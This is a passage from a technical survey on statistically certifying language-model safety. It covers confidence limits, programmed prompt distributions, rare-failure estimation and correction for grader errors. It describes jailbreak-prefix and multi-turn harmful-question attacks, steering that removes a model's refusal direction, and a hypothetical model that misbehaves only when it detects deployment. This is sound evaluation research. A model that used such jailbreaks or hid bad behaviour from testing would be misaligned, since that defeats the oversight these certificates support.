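Dietrich and colleagues recommend the binomial limit for checking a finished system, and a scenario program when the same data must also determine the system's design. For a threshold with a stated confidence, they prefer the one-variable scenario program to conformal prediction, which needed more data in their comparison. The two methods give the same threshold when the user chooses the same rank, so they differ in how users set the rank and the sample size.

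The cost column below gives the number of prompts needed to support a figure of 1% when none fails. These numbers are for 95% confidence, except the conformal one, which is for an average of 1% and has no confidence level.

| Method | Question answered | Fixed beforehand | Assumptions | Cost | Best use for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | How often does the model fail? | Failure criterion, sample size | i.i.d. trials of a fixed model | 299 | Main safety limit for a finished model |
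| Scenario program | What score will new responses rarely exceed? | Variables, number of discards, sample size | i.i.d. cases; convexity for the standard bound | 299 with one variable; more with others | Scores without a natural pass mark |
| Conformal prediction | What threshold has the right error rate on average? | Scoring rule, target rate, sample size | Exchangeable cases | 99 | Output filters that developers recalibrate often |
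| Hoeffding's inequality | How far is the true average from the observed one? | Sample size | Independent scores within known limits | 14,979 | Averages of graded scores |
| Sequential ratio test | Which of two failure rates fits better? | Both rates, both error limits | i.i.d. trials of a fixed model | 585 for 0.5% against 1% | Accept-or-reject decisions when runs are expensive |
| Confidence sequence | What is the limit whenever testing stops? | Betting rule, confidence | i.i.d. trials for the version used here | 984 with even bets | Long evaluations without a planned end |

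## Certificates for language models over programmed prompt distributions

A Clopper–Pearson limit applies to one input distribution, so testers have to define that distribution precisely enough to sample from it. A research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign does this by writing programs that generate prompts at random. The group has used them to measure social bias, reading comprehension and dangerous answers in conversations. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for writing such programs.

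Each time, the researchers write a program whose random choices produce a prompt, run it n times independently, and send the resulting prompts to the model. A grader marks each response as a pass or a failure. From the counts, they compute a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, usually at 95% confidence, which they call a certificate. The i.i.d. assumption holds because every run of the program starts afresh, and the method works on closed models because it needs only their responses. A short program can define billions of prompts, and a larger set of prompts does not require more runs.

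### Bias between matching prompts

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) start from two prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. For example, one prompt has the model complete a sentence about a man's profession, and the other a sentence about a woman's. Their tool, LLMCert-B, draws a random prefix and puts it in front of both prompts. The model answers each prompt separately, and an automatic detector checks whether the two answers treat the groups differently. Each trial is therefore a pair of responses, which can fail even if neither response would look biased alone.

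The experiments used 250 pairs about gender and 48 about race, with 50 prefixes drawn and a separate interval computed for each pair. The prefixes came from three distributions: random tokens, random mixtures of known jailbreak instructions, and one jailbreak with small random changes to its numerical representation inside the model. The last requires access to the model's internals, so the experiments used it only on open models.

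Random tokens had little effect on the gender pairs. For all nine models, the average interval for the probability of an unbiased result ran from about 92% or 93% to 100%. Even 50 unbiased results in 50 trials would give an interval of 92.9% to 100%, so bias was uncommon, but these results can't distinguish the models. The models differed more under the jailbreak mixtures, where the average interval was 22% to 42% for Mistral-7B, 44% to 67% for GPT-3.5, 80% to 96% for GPT-4, and 92% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

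Some models passed by refusing to answer, which counts as unbiased because both groups get the same refusal. The detector also agreed with human judgements of the gender pairs in only 76% of cases.

Chaudhary and colleagues also ran every pair with the main jailbreak in its original wording. With this fixed prefix, 99.9% of GPT-4's results on the gender pairs were unbiased, compared with 80% to 96% for the mixtures. On the race pairs, however, 72.9% of Mistral-7B's results were unbiased with the original wording, compared with 85% to 99% for the mixtures. Testing one wording can therefore understate or overstate the risk from its variants.

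### Reading with distracting passages

In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) use a program to generate questions from a knowledge graph, a database that links items such as drugs and diseases by relations such as "treats". The program picks a small set of linked items and turns it into a question, such as which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for people with another. It then supplies a passage about each item, so the model can find the answer by reading. It may shuffle the passages and add distractors about items that have a similar relation but are not the answer. The model chooses from several options, and its choice is graded by a simple text match.

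The preprint of this work, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024), covers nine types of medical question and 50 starting points in a general-knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. Each interval is computed from 250 prompts. The table shows the share of correct answers on the general-knowledge questions, averaged over the 50 starting points.

| Model | Fixed questions | Random prompts without distractors | Random prompts with distractors |
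|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87% | 80–89% | 64–75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81% | 72–83% | 43–56% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 63% | 54–66% | 33–45% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 38% | 30–41% | 22–33% |

Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks inflate performance, because the fixed-question scores approach or exceed the upper limits. These scores are a little high, but across 13 model versions and both graphs, 25 of the 26 fall within the average interval for random prompts without distractors. The fixed questions were also slightly easier because they always used the same name for each item. The large drop in performance comes from the distractors, which make the input distribution harder.

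The fixed questions were a random sample from the graph, so they could also support a Clopper–Pearson interval. Unlike a fixed set, a program lets testers draw new questions for every model, including questions too recent to be in its training data.

### Conversations as random paths

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), extends the method to conversations. Their framework, QRLLM (later renamed C³LLM), starts from 68 harmful requests in a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. Each request defines a scenario, for which language models wrote related but less openly harmful questions. The researchers kept 100 questions per scenario and linked those with similar meanings to form a graph.

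A test conversation consists of five questions from the graph, and the model sees the earlier questions and its own answers to them. *Lumos* (Chaudhary et al.) requires that no answer in the conversation be harmful. GPT-4o is the grader.

The researchers tried four ways of choosing the questions:

- **Random:** the program picks questions without following the links, and gives each one a 20% chance of a randomly assembled jailbreak prefix.
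- **Path:** each question is linked to the one before.
- **Targeted path:** the path must also end on a question close to the original request.
- **Adaptive:** the choice of the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one.

One scenario combined with one of these distributions is a specification. There are 272 specifications, and with 50 conversations for each, every model went through 13,600 conversations. For each distribution, the researchers report the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits across scenarios. These are the results for the 28 chemical and biological scenarios, as probabilities that a conversation fails:

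| Model | Random | Path | Targeted path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 22.1–49.8% | 22.9–50.8% | 21.2–48.8% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 31.8–60.7% | 43.2–71.8% | 45.2–73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 11.6–35.9% | 19.5–45.7% | 14.6–40.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 7.2–29.1% | 4.5–24.3% | 10.1–33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% |

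Failure rates were generally higher for cybercrime, where DeepSeek-R1's median interval reached 72.1% to 93.5% under the random distribution and Claude Sonnet 4's reached 19.5% to 46.7% under the targeted and adaptive distributions.

DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large had the highest failure rates, and both had helped write the questions. That may be a coincidence, but a model might be more likely to answer questions written in its own style.

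### How much 50 conversations can show

The formula gives Claude Sonnet 4's interval of 0.1% to 10.6% for one failure in 50. With no failures, the upper limit would still be 7.1%, so 50 conversations are too few to establish that a model rarely fails, although they are enough to detect frequent failure.

Wang and colleagues chose 50 conversations because the intervals seemed to stabilise at about that number. The intervals shrink more slowly after that, but a larger sample still narrows them substantially. At a failure rate of 50%, the interval is 29 percentage points wide with 50 conversations and 14 points wide with 200.

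The medians also lack the 95% confidence of the intervals used to compute them. With 28 independent intervals, the chance that all of them are correct can be as low as 24%. Dividing the 5% chance of error among the 28 intervals, as in the earlier example of 20 languages, would raise the upper limit for one failure in 50 from 10.6% to about 17%.

The published medians are probably a fair guide to a typical scenario in the set, because several intervals would usually have to err in the same direction for a median to be wrong. But the certificates apply only to individual scenarios. DeepSeek-R1's "certified lower bound" of over 70% for cybercrime is the median of the lower bounds for 40 scenarios. It is not a bound for every scenario, or for cybercrime requests in general, since the 40 scenarios are not a random sample of such requests.

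### One model under several distributions

DeepSeek-R1's interval for chemical and biological scenarios is 55.4% to 82.1% under the random distribution and 21.2% to 48.8% under the adaptive one, which correspond to 35 and 17 failures in 50. The intervals don't overlap, but both can be correct because the failure probability depends on how the program chooses questions and whether it adds jailbreaks. Only the random distribution has jailbreak prefixes, so the comparison can't separate their effect from that of question order.

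The choice of distribution also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large have the same median interval under the random distribution, but under the adaptive one their intervals correspond to 17 and 30 failures in 50. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest interval in every column for both kinds of harm, which is stronger evidence of its relative safety than any single column, but each of its median intervals overlaps with gpt-oss-120b's corresponding interval.

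A 2026 article by the paper's Amazon co-authors, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, presents the distributions as levels of attacker skill, rising from independent questions to linked questions to adaptive choice. The results don't follow this order. With jailbreak prefixes added, independent questions produced the highest failure rates for DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large in both categories. The paper also says the targeted path always raised the failure rate above that of the ordinary path, but it did so in only eight of ten comparisons, made no difference in one, and lowered the rate in the other.

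The article adds results for Amazon's own Nova Premier. Its failure rates were consistently low, largely because its built-in guardrails often block unsafe content, so the certificate applies to the model and guardrails together.

### Conversations that are not equally likely

A failure probability of 0.4 means that 40% of the conversations the program generates would fail. The same percentage applies to all possible conversations only if each is equally likely, and on a graph they usually aren't. In the path distribution, the program chooses with equal probability among the linked questions it hasn't yet used, so a path with five choices at each of the four steps is 256 times as likely as one with 20 choices at each step.

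Jailbreak prefixes have a similar effect on the random distribution. If each of five questions has a 20% chance of getting a prefix, 33% of the generated conversations contain no prefix. Yet the prefixes can take so many forms that conversations without one make up only a tiny share of all possible conversations. A model that fails exactly when a conversation contains a prefix would have a failure probability of 67% but would fail on nearly every possible conversation.

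When the program chooses questions adaptively, each question depends on the model's earlier behaviour in that conversation. The 50 conversations are still independent runs of the same procedure, so the interval is valid, but the distribution of questions differs between models. In the researchers' samples, gpt-oss-120b refused about 20% of questions and Claude Sonnet 4 about 15%, and each refusal changed what the program was likely to ask next. The adaptive results therefore compare models' failure rates under the same questioning strategy, while the other three columns compare them on the same distribution of questions.

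### The comparison with fixed tests

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed test sets understate risk. To check this, they sent each scenario's 100 questions to the models both one at a time and in 20 fixed conversations of five questions. They counted the specifications in which the certificate's lower limit was more than five percentage points above the failure rate on the fixed test.

Across the five models, this clear understatement occurred in 982 of 1,360 specifications (72%) for the single questions and in 170 (12.5%) for the fixed conversations. The fixed conversations are a fairer comparison than the single questions because a conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If a model failed on 10% of questions regardless of context, 41% of five-question conversations would contain a failure. The count covers only understatements, so it leaves out cases where the fixed conversations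 gave a failure rate above the certificate's upper limit.

The researchers acknowledge that the tests are only roughly comparable. They do have direct evidence that context matters, since models sometimes refused a question on its own but gave a harmful answer to it within a conversation. A test made up only of single questions, whether fixed or generated by a program, would miss those failures.

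### Lumos: programs that others can read and change

A critic could object that the researchers chose the distributions themselves and could have obtained almost any failure rate by choosing others. *Lumos* answers that a distribution written as a program can be inspected, and that anyone who disagrees with it can change it and rerun the test. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that ordinary scripts mix the definition of the test so thoroughly with the code for running it that policymakers and safety researchers who aren't engineers can't check the definition.

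A Lumos program draws items from a graph, inserts them into a prompt template, queries the model and passes the response to a grader. For a conversation, it picks a question from the graph, then a linked question, then another it hasn't used. One instruction at the top sets the confidence, the number of runs and the statistical method. The programmer can weight some items more heavily by changing one function. The researchers rewrote examples of the bias, reading and conversation tests in Lumos, and turned the ordinary path test into the adaptive one by changing a few lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote correct programs from descriptions of all the tests they tried, though the researchers had to refine some descriptions up to three times.

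The runs are i.i.d. only if every outside tool the program calls carries nothing over from one run to the next and behaves the same way throughout the test. A grader that is itself a language model therefore needs a fresh session for each run. Lumos handles its own random draws correctly, but it can't stop a company from updating a hosted grader during the test, so the tester has to check for such updates separately.

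The researchers adapted the bias program to test whether models reveal private email addresses. They replaced the jailbreak instructions and used BEAVER to bound the probability of a leak for each prompt. Averaged over ten base prompts, the leak probability for Qwen-3 4B was at least 24%. When they instead sampled one response per prompt at the model's default settings, the interval was 1% to 6%. They attribute the difference to the settings for choosing tokens, because BEAVER considers all the responses the model could generate.

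They also tested two models that answer questions about images, using 200 simulated road scenes for each combination of task and weather. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL was correct 78% to 88% of the time in clear weather but only 3% to 10% of the time in heavy rain. The researchers call this a critical safety failure, but it is less alarming given how the test is defined. The road is always clear, so the correct answer is always "yes", and a model could score 100% without looking at the image. In the failure they show, Qwen2-VL was too cautious, advising against the turn because visibility was poor.

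The braking test is better evidence of danger than the right-turn test because the road is sometimes blocked and sometimes open. In clear weather, the other model, Llava, was correct only 19% to 30% of the time, and in one scene it said there was no need to stop for a barrier directly ahead. Adding blocked roads to the right-turn test would address the concern that a model can pass it too easily by always saying "yes".

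## Failures too rare to appear in the test sample

If a model passes 3,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For a model that receives a million prompts a day, that would mean 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure, and even that rate could produce many failures at the largest services. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, which would allow up to about 2,500 failures a day at that rate.

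Researchers have tried three ways to estimate the probability of rare failures from a modest number of samples. They extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test, sample from a deliberately less safe model and correct for the difference, or break the failure into a chain of more likely steps. Each method needs fewer samples because it makes assumptions that a Clopper–Pearson limit doesn't, for example about the shape of a distribution's tail.

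### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that passes once might still fail one time in a thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a single prompt x produces a failure its elicitation probability, q(x). If testers can measure q(x), they get a value for every prompt even when no response fails, and the highest values in a small test give some indication of how high the values would go in a larger test.

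The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores and pairs each with S, the share of test prompts that score at least as high. It then fits a straight line to these ten points:

ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. To forecast the worst of n new prompts, the tester sets S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converts this score back into a probability.

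The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel family, has an upper tail that is a straight line on this plot. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, but they don't prove that elicitation probabilities must follow it.

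Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. On a Gumbel tail, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It falls from 6 to 4 in the test sample, so it should fall to 2.67 at one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

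Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each question. Sampling thousands of responses to each prompt would have required too much computation, so they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per question, which takes a single forward pass. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

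The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when made from 900 prompts for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts instead of just the tail, was too low in 72%. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

The forecasts that missed were often far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average.

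Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 prompts, with one response to each. This chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce a failure. Forecasts made from 1,000 test prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

A forecast of this kind is an estimate without a confidence level, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. The forecast can be wrong without any sign in the test data if the tail has a different shape beyond the test. In the example above, the exponent might fall by 2 with every tenfold increase in prompts instead of shrinking by a third. Both curves pass through 10⁻⁶ at 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ at 1,000, and halfway between they differ by only about a quarter, which is too little to detect with ten noisy points. But at 100,000 prompts the forecast is 1.7%,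 while the alternative curve reaches 100%.

### Sampling from a less safe model

The forecasts would be more informative if they used the probability of any harmful response instead of the probability of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues estimate this broader probability with importance sampling. They draw responses from a proposal model, a version of the original model altered to give harmful responses more often, and then reweight the results to estimate how often the original would give them.

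For a given prompt, let f(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and g(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the grader marks y as a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is a sum over all responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by g(y) leaves it unchanged:

q = Σ f(y) h(y) = Σ g(y) × [f(y)/g(y)] × h(y)

The second sum is the average value of [f(y)/g(y)] × h(y) over responses drawn from the proposal. Testers therefore draw k responses from the proposal, give each failure a weight of f(y)/g(y), add up the weights and divide by k. The average of this estimate over repeated samples is q, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original can.

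Suppose a prompt has two possible harmful responses. The original model gives the first with probability 0.00008 and the second with probability 0.00002, so q is 0.0001. The proposal gives them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, so each has a weight of 0.0002. If 46 of 100 responses from the proposal are harmful, the estimate is 46 × 0.0002/100, or 0.000092. The standard error is about 10% of the true value. Sampling from the original model would take about a million responses to reach the same precision.

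A third harmful response, which the original gives with probability 0.0009 and the proposal with probability 0.00001, raises the true q to 0.001. In 99.9% of samples of 100, this response never appears, and the estimate stays near 0.0001, ten times too low, with the same small standard error. In the remaining 0.1%, it appears with a weight of 90 and raises the estimate to about 0.9. The average over all samples is still correct, but a tester who draws one sample of 100 will almost certainly get a wrong estimate and see no sign of the error.

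Angell and colleagues build the proposal by steering, which means changing the model's internal activations as it generates text. They find the direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests and partly remove it, which makes the model less likely to refuse. They also mix in the original model's probabilities at each token, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original model can. This meets the condition in the proof, but a tester needs a stronger one. If the two models have equal weight at each token, a 100-token response could still be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely under the proposal than under the original model.

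On the 313 queries from the repeated-sampling test, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no failure, so it didn't test the method on failures too rare for ordinary sampling to find, where it would be most useful. One of the published estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small for 10,000 ordinary samples to confirm.

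Importance sampling can give a lower limit on the probability of failure, however poor the proposal distribution. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. One-twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit at 95% confidence. Adding up the exact probabilities of the failures found, as in a tree search, gives a lower limit that is certain. An upper limit from importance sampling would require knowing how much of the failure probability the proposal misses.

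The estimates also show that a result for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For Phi-4, the estimated failure probability of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷, but for one rewording it was 0.19. In a direct check with 100 responses per prompt, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5% of the original queries, compared with 31% when each query was replaced by its riskiest rewording.

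The estimates were then used to forecast the highest failure probability among n unseen prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Estimates for 30% of the rewordings predicted the risk in the other 70% well. However, the split was random, so almost every original query had rewordings in both groups, and the forecast covered only about twice as many prompts as the test. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar questions but provides little evidence about new questions.

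### Breaking a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting needs a score that measures how close a case is to failing. The tester sets a series of rising thresholds, L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, where the last one marks actual failure. A case can't pass a high threshold without passing the lower ones, so

Pr(failure) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1))

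where s is the score. A probability of one in a million becomes six steps with a probability of one in ten each. With 1,000 independent samples per step, the result would have a standard error of about 23%, for 6,000 samples in total. Direct sampling would need about 18 million for the same precision.

The difficult part is getting samples that have already passed a threshold. The usual solution is to discard the cases below it, copy the rest, and change each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that would take it back below the threshold. *SCARCE* (2026) adds the condition that the last threshold must coincide with the true failure event. If the score comes from a toxicity classifier but the failure criterion is a human judgement, the product gives the probability of a high classifier score rather than the probability of failure.

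*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a problem that Wu and Hilton set out in 2024. A model reads a random prompt and outputs its most probable next token. The task is to estimate the probability that this output is a particular token, when the true value lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton used small transformers with one, two or four layers and eight simple prompt distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words. They found the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion prompts, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls.

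Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the target token, with methods that don't need to find such a prompt. The best of those methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations on n ordinary prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial activations, and QLD counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

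The splitting method of Parulekar and Liu also works on activations. It scores each activation by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and a score of at least zero counts as a failure. The algorithm starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts, sets the first threshold at the 60th percentile of their scores, and keeps the activations above it. It copies these survivors at random until there are 2,000 again, moves each copy 900 times, and sets the next threshold. About 40% survive each round, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. The moves follow a distribution that the researchers fitted to activations from 65,536 prompts.

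The table gives the average loss across the eight prompt distributions, where lower is better. The loss in the first pair of columns penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally, while the loss in the second pair penalises underestimates much more.

| Model | Splitting, equal penalty | QLD, equal penalty | Splitting, low estimates cost more | QLD, low estimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
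| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

QLD performs best under the second penalty because it tends to overestimate. In a safety decision, a low estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model, so this bias may be preferable to the smaller but less predictable errors of splitting. QLD also takes only 1.3 seconds per target token on the two-layer model, compared with almost seven minutes for splitting.

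Importance sampling had a higher average loss than both, although Wu and Hilton had found it better than QLD. The results probably differ mainly because the two papers treated estimates of zero differently. Importance sampling often drew no prompt that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu scored the estimates without this adjustment, which is impossible in practice because the true rates are unknown. They also corrected an error in the QLD code.

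Splitting gives an unbiased estimate only for the distribution it samples from, which here is the fitted one. Parulekar and Liu used 12 target tokens and hexadecimal prompts to test how much the fit matters. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low under their standard choice, a distribution with heavier tails than the normal, compared with 11 under a normal distribution.

The usual checks wouldn't have caught these errors. When the researchers ran the method five times per token, the five estimates typically agreed to within about a quarter, while errors varied between tokens by up to three orders of magnitude. The random moves also appeared to work normally in runs whose estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe the results, which come only from very small models, as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

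Two other methods apply splitting to larger models. Liu and colleagues fix a prompt and split partly written responses. Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and the model's activations suggest that two of them are heading towards failure. The algorithm draws 50 copies from those two, which share their total weight of 0.02, and 50 from the other 98, which share 0.98. The model then continues all 100 copies, and the estimated failure probability is the total weight of the responses that fail. This estimate is unbiased however the algorithm groups the responses, so misleading activations only make it noisier. Testers can regrade the same responses if they change the failure criterion.

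Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to prompts instead, using only the model's responses. They use a separate open model to turn a random vector into a string of tokens, then change the vector step by step to find prompts that produce longer and longer responses. This worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. The token strings need not resemble users' requests, and Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

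### Failures with a separate cause

All three approaches work best when rare failures are extreme versions of something common. The sample may contain no sign of a failure that has a separate cause. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply with any request, and a test uses 1,000 prompts. There is a 95% chance that none of them contains the phrase, and a 99% chance that at least one of the next 90,000 prompts will.

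The ten highest scores in the test would then come from ordinary prompts. They might fit a straight line perfectly and still give a forecast that is far too low. Importance sampling over responses could be accurate for every tested prompt and still give no information about the phrase. Splitting over prompts could find the phrase if part of it raised the score, but not if only the complete phrase did. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe a related problem in engineering. When failures lie in several separate regions, samples can get trapped near one of them, which makes the estimate inaccurate.

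Wu and Hilton discuss a harder case, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves badly only in deployment. They suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. A search might still fail to find the inputs that trigger the bad behavior. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. This is why they remain interested in methods such as QLD, even though importance sampling did better in their experiments.

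The hidden phrase does not affect the ordinary limit, because the limit's confidence level doesn't depend on what causes the failures. A test of 1,000 prompts without a failure supports a failure probability of at most 0.3%, and the phrase adds only 0.005% to that probability.

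## When the grader makes mistakes

Because graders make mistakes, even a very large test may not give a valid limit on real failures. For example, testing more conversations would narrow QRLLM's intervals, but only around the rate at which GPT-4o flags conversations.

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Researchers usually estimate both by comparing the grader's labels with human labels, which they treat as correct.

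### From flags to failures

Let p be the failure probability and f the probability that the grader flags an output. A flag is either a real failure that the grader catches or an acceptable output that it flags by mistake, so

f = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a model fails 0.5% of the time, and its grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. Out of 10,000 responses, 50 are failures, and the grader flags 45 of them. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 acceptable responses, so 82% of its 244 flags are wrong. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the flag rate is 2.7%. The failure rate is also below this limit, but the limit is too high to support a claim of "at most 1%", even though the model meets that tolerance. A larger test wouldn't help, because this grader would flag 2% of responses even from a model that never failed.

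Real graders can be wrong about as often. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 responses that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and judged only 22% of them to be harmful. The responses were to harmful requests, most of which were sent with jailbreaks.

A grader that misses failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught about a fifth of failure patterns in agents that handle customer transactions. Since f is at least TPR × p, p can be as high as f/TPR. With a TPR of 20%, 1,000 responses without a flag put an upper bound of 0.30% on f but only 1.5% on p.

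The grader's two error rates and the true failure rate p determine whether flags overstate or understate failures. In a human check of 500 responses from audio models, *SARSteer* (2025) found that the grader had flagged 43 of 314 safe responses and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. The paper therefore treats its flagged rates as upper bounds on the true rates. With these error rates, the bound holds on average unless more than about 89% of responses are unsafe. But the grader would flag about 14% of responses from a perfectly safe model, so the bound is too loose to show that a failure rate is below a small tolerance.

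If the two error rates are known, solving the equation for p corrects the estimate:

p = (f − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula in a study of scientific peer review, where GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of review items were similar. The researchers estimated a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2% from 164 human-labelled pairs, then used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs.

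When failures are rare, a small error in the estimated FPR can greatly change the corrected rate. In the 10,000-response example, f is 2.44%, and the true FPR of 2% gives the correct failure rate, 0.5%. An estimated FPR of 1.5% would give 1.06%, and an estimate of 2.5% would give −0.07%. Negative results occur in practice. On a film catalogue, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels for estimating one of the error rates, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

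### A corrected threshold for certification

In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a test meant to have at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose failure probability is at or above the tolerance ε. The test uses a small random sample that both people and the grader label, and a much larger one that only the grader labels.

The small sample provides estimates of TPR and FPR. These convert the tolerance for failures into a tolerance for flags:

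ε′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × ε

Comparing the flagged rate directly with ε′ would certify too many unsafe models, because the estimates might be wrong in the model's favour. The test therefore lowers the threshold to

ε′ − 1.645 √(ε′(1 − ε′)/N + ε² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − ε)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀)

where N is the size of the large sample, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable outputs in the small one. The three terms under the root are the variances due to the large sample, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR.

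For example, suppose the tolerance is 25%, and people label 100 outputs and find 20 failures. The grader flags 19 of these failures and 4 of the 80 acceptable outputs, so its TPR is 95% and its FPR is 5%. The tolerance for flags is then 27.5%, and with 10,000 grader-labelled outputs the threshold is 23.8%. If the grader flags 2,300 of the 10,000, or 23%, the model passes. The 100 human labels alone would not be enough for the model to pass, since 20 failures in 100 give an upper limit of 27.7% on the failure rate.

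Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on two small toxicity classifiers, and on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Over 1,000 repetitions per setting, the rate of false certification stayed at or below about 5%. With a good grader, the corrected test certified acceptable models more often than a test on the human labels alone. In simulations with a TPR of 95%, this advantage was large at an FPR of 5% and was gone at 50%. A hypothetical test given the exact error rates did better than every practical method, so having to estimate those rates accounts for much of the remaining shortfall.

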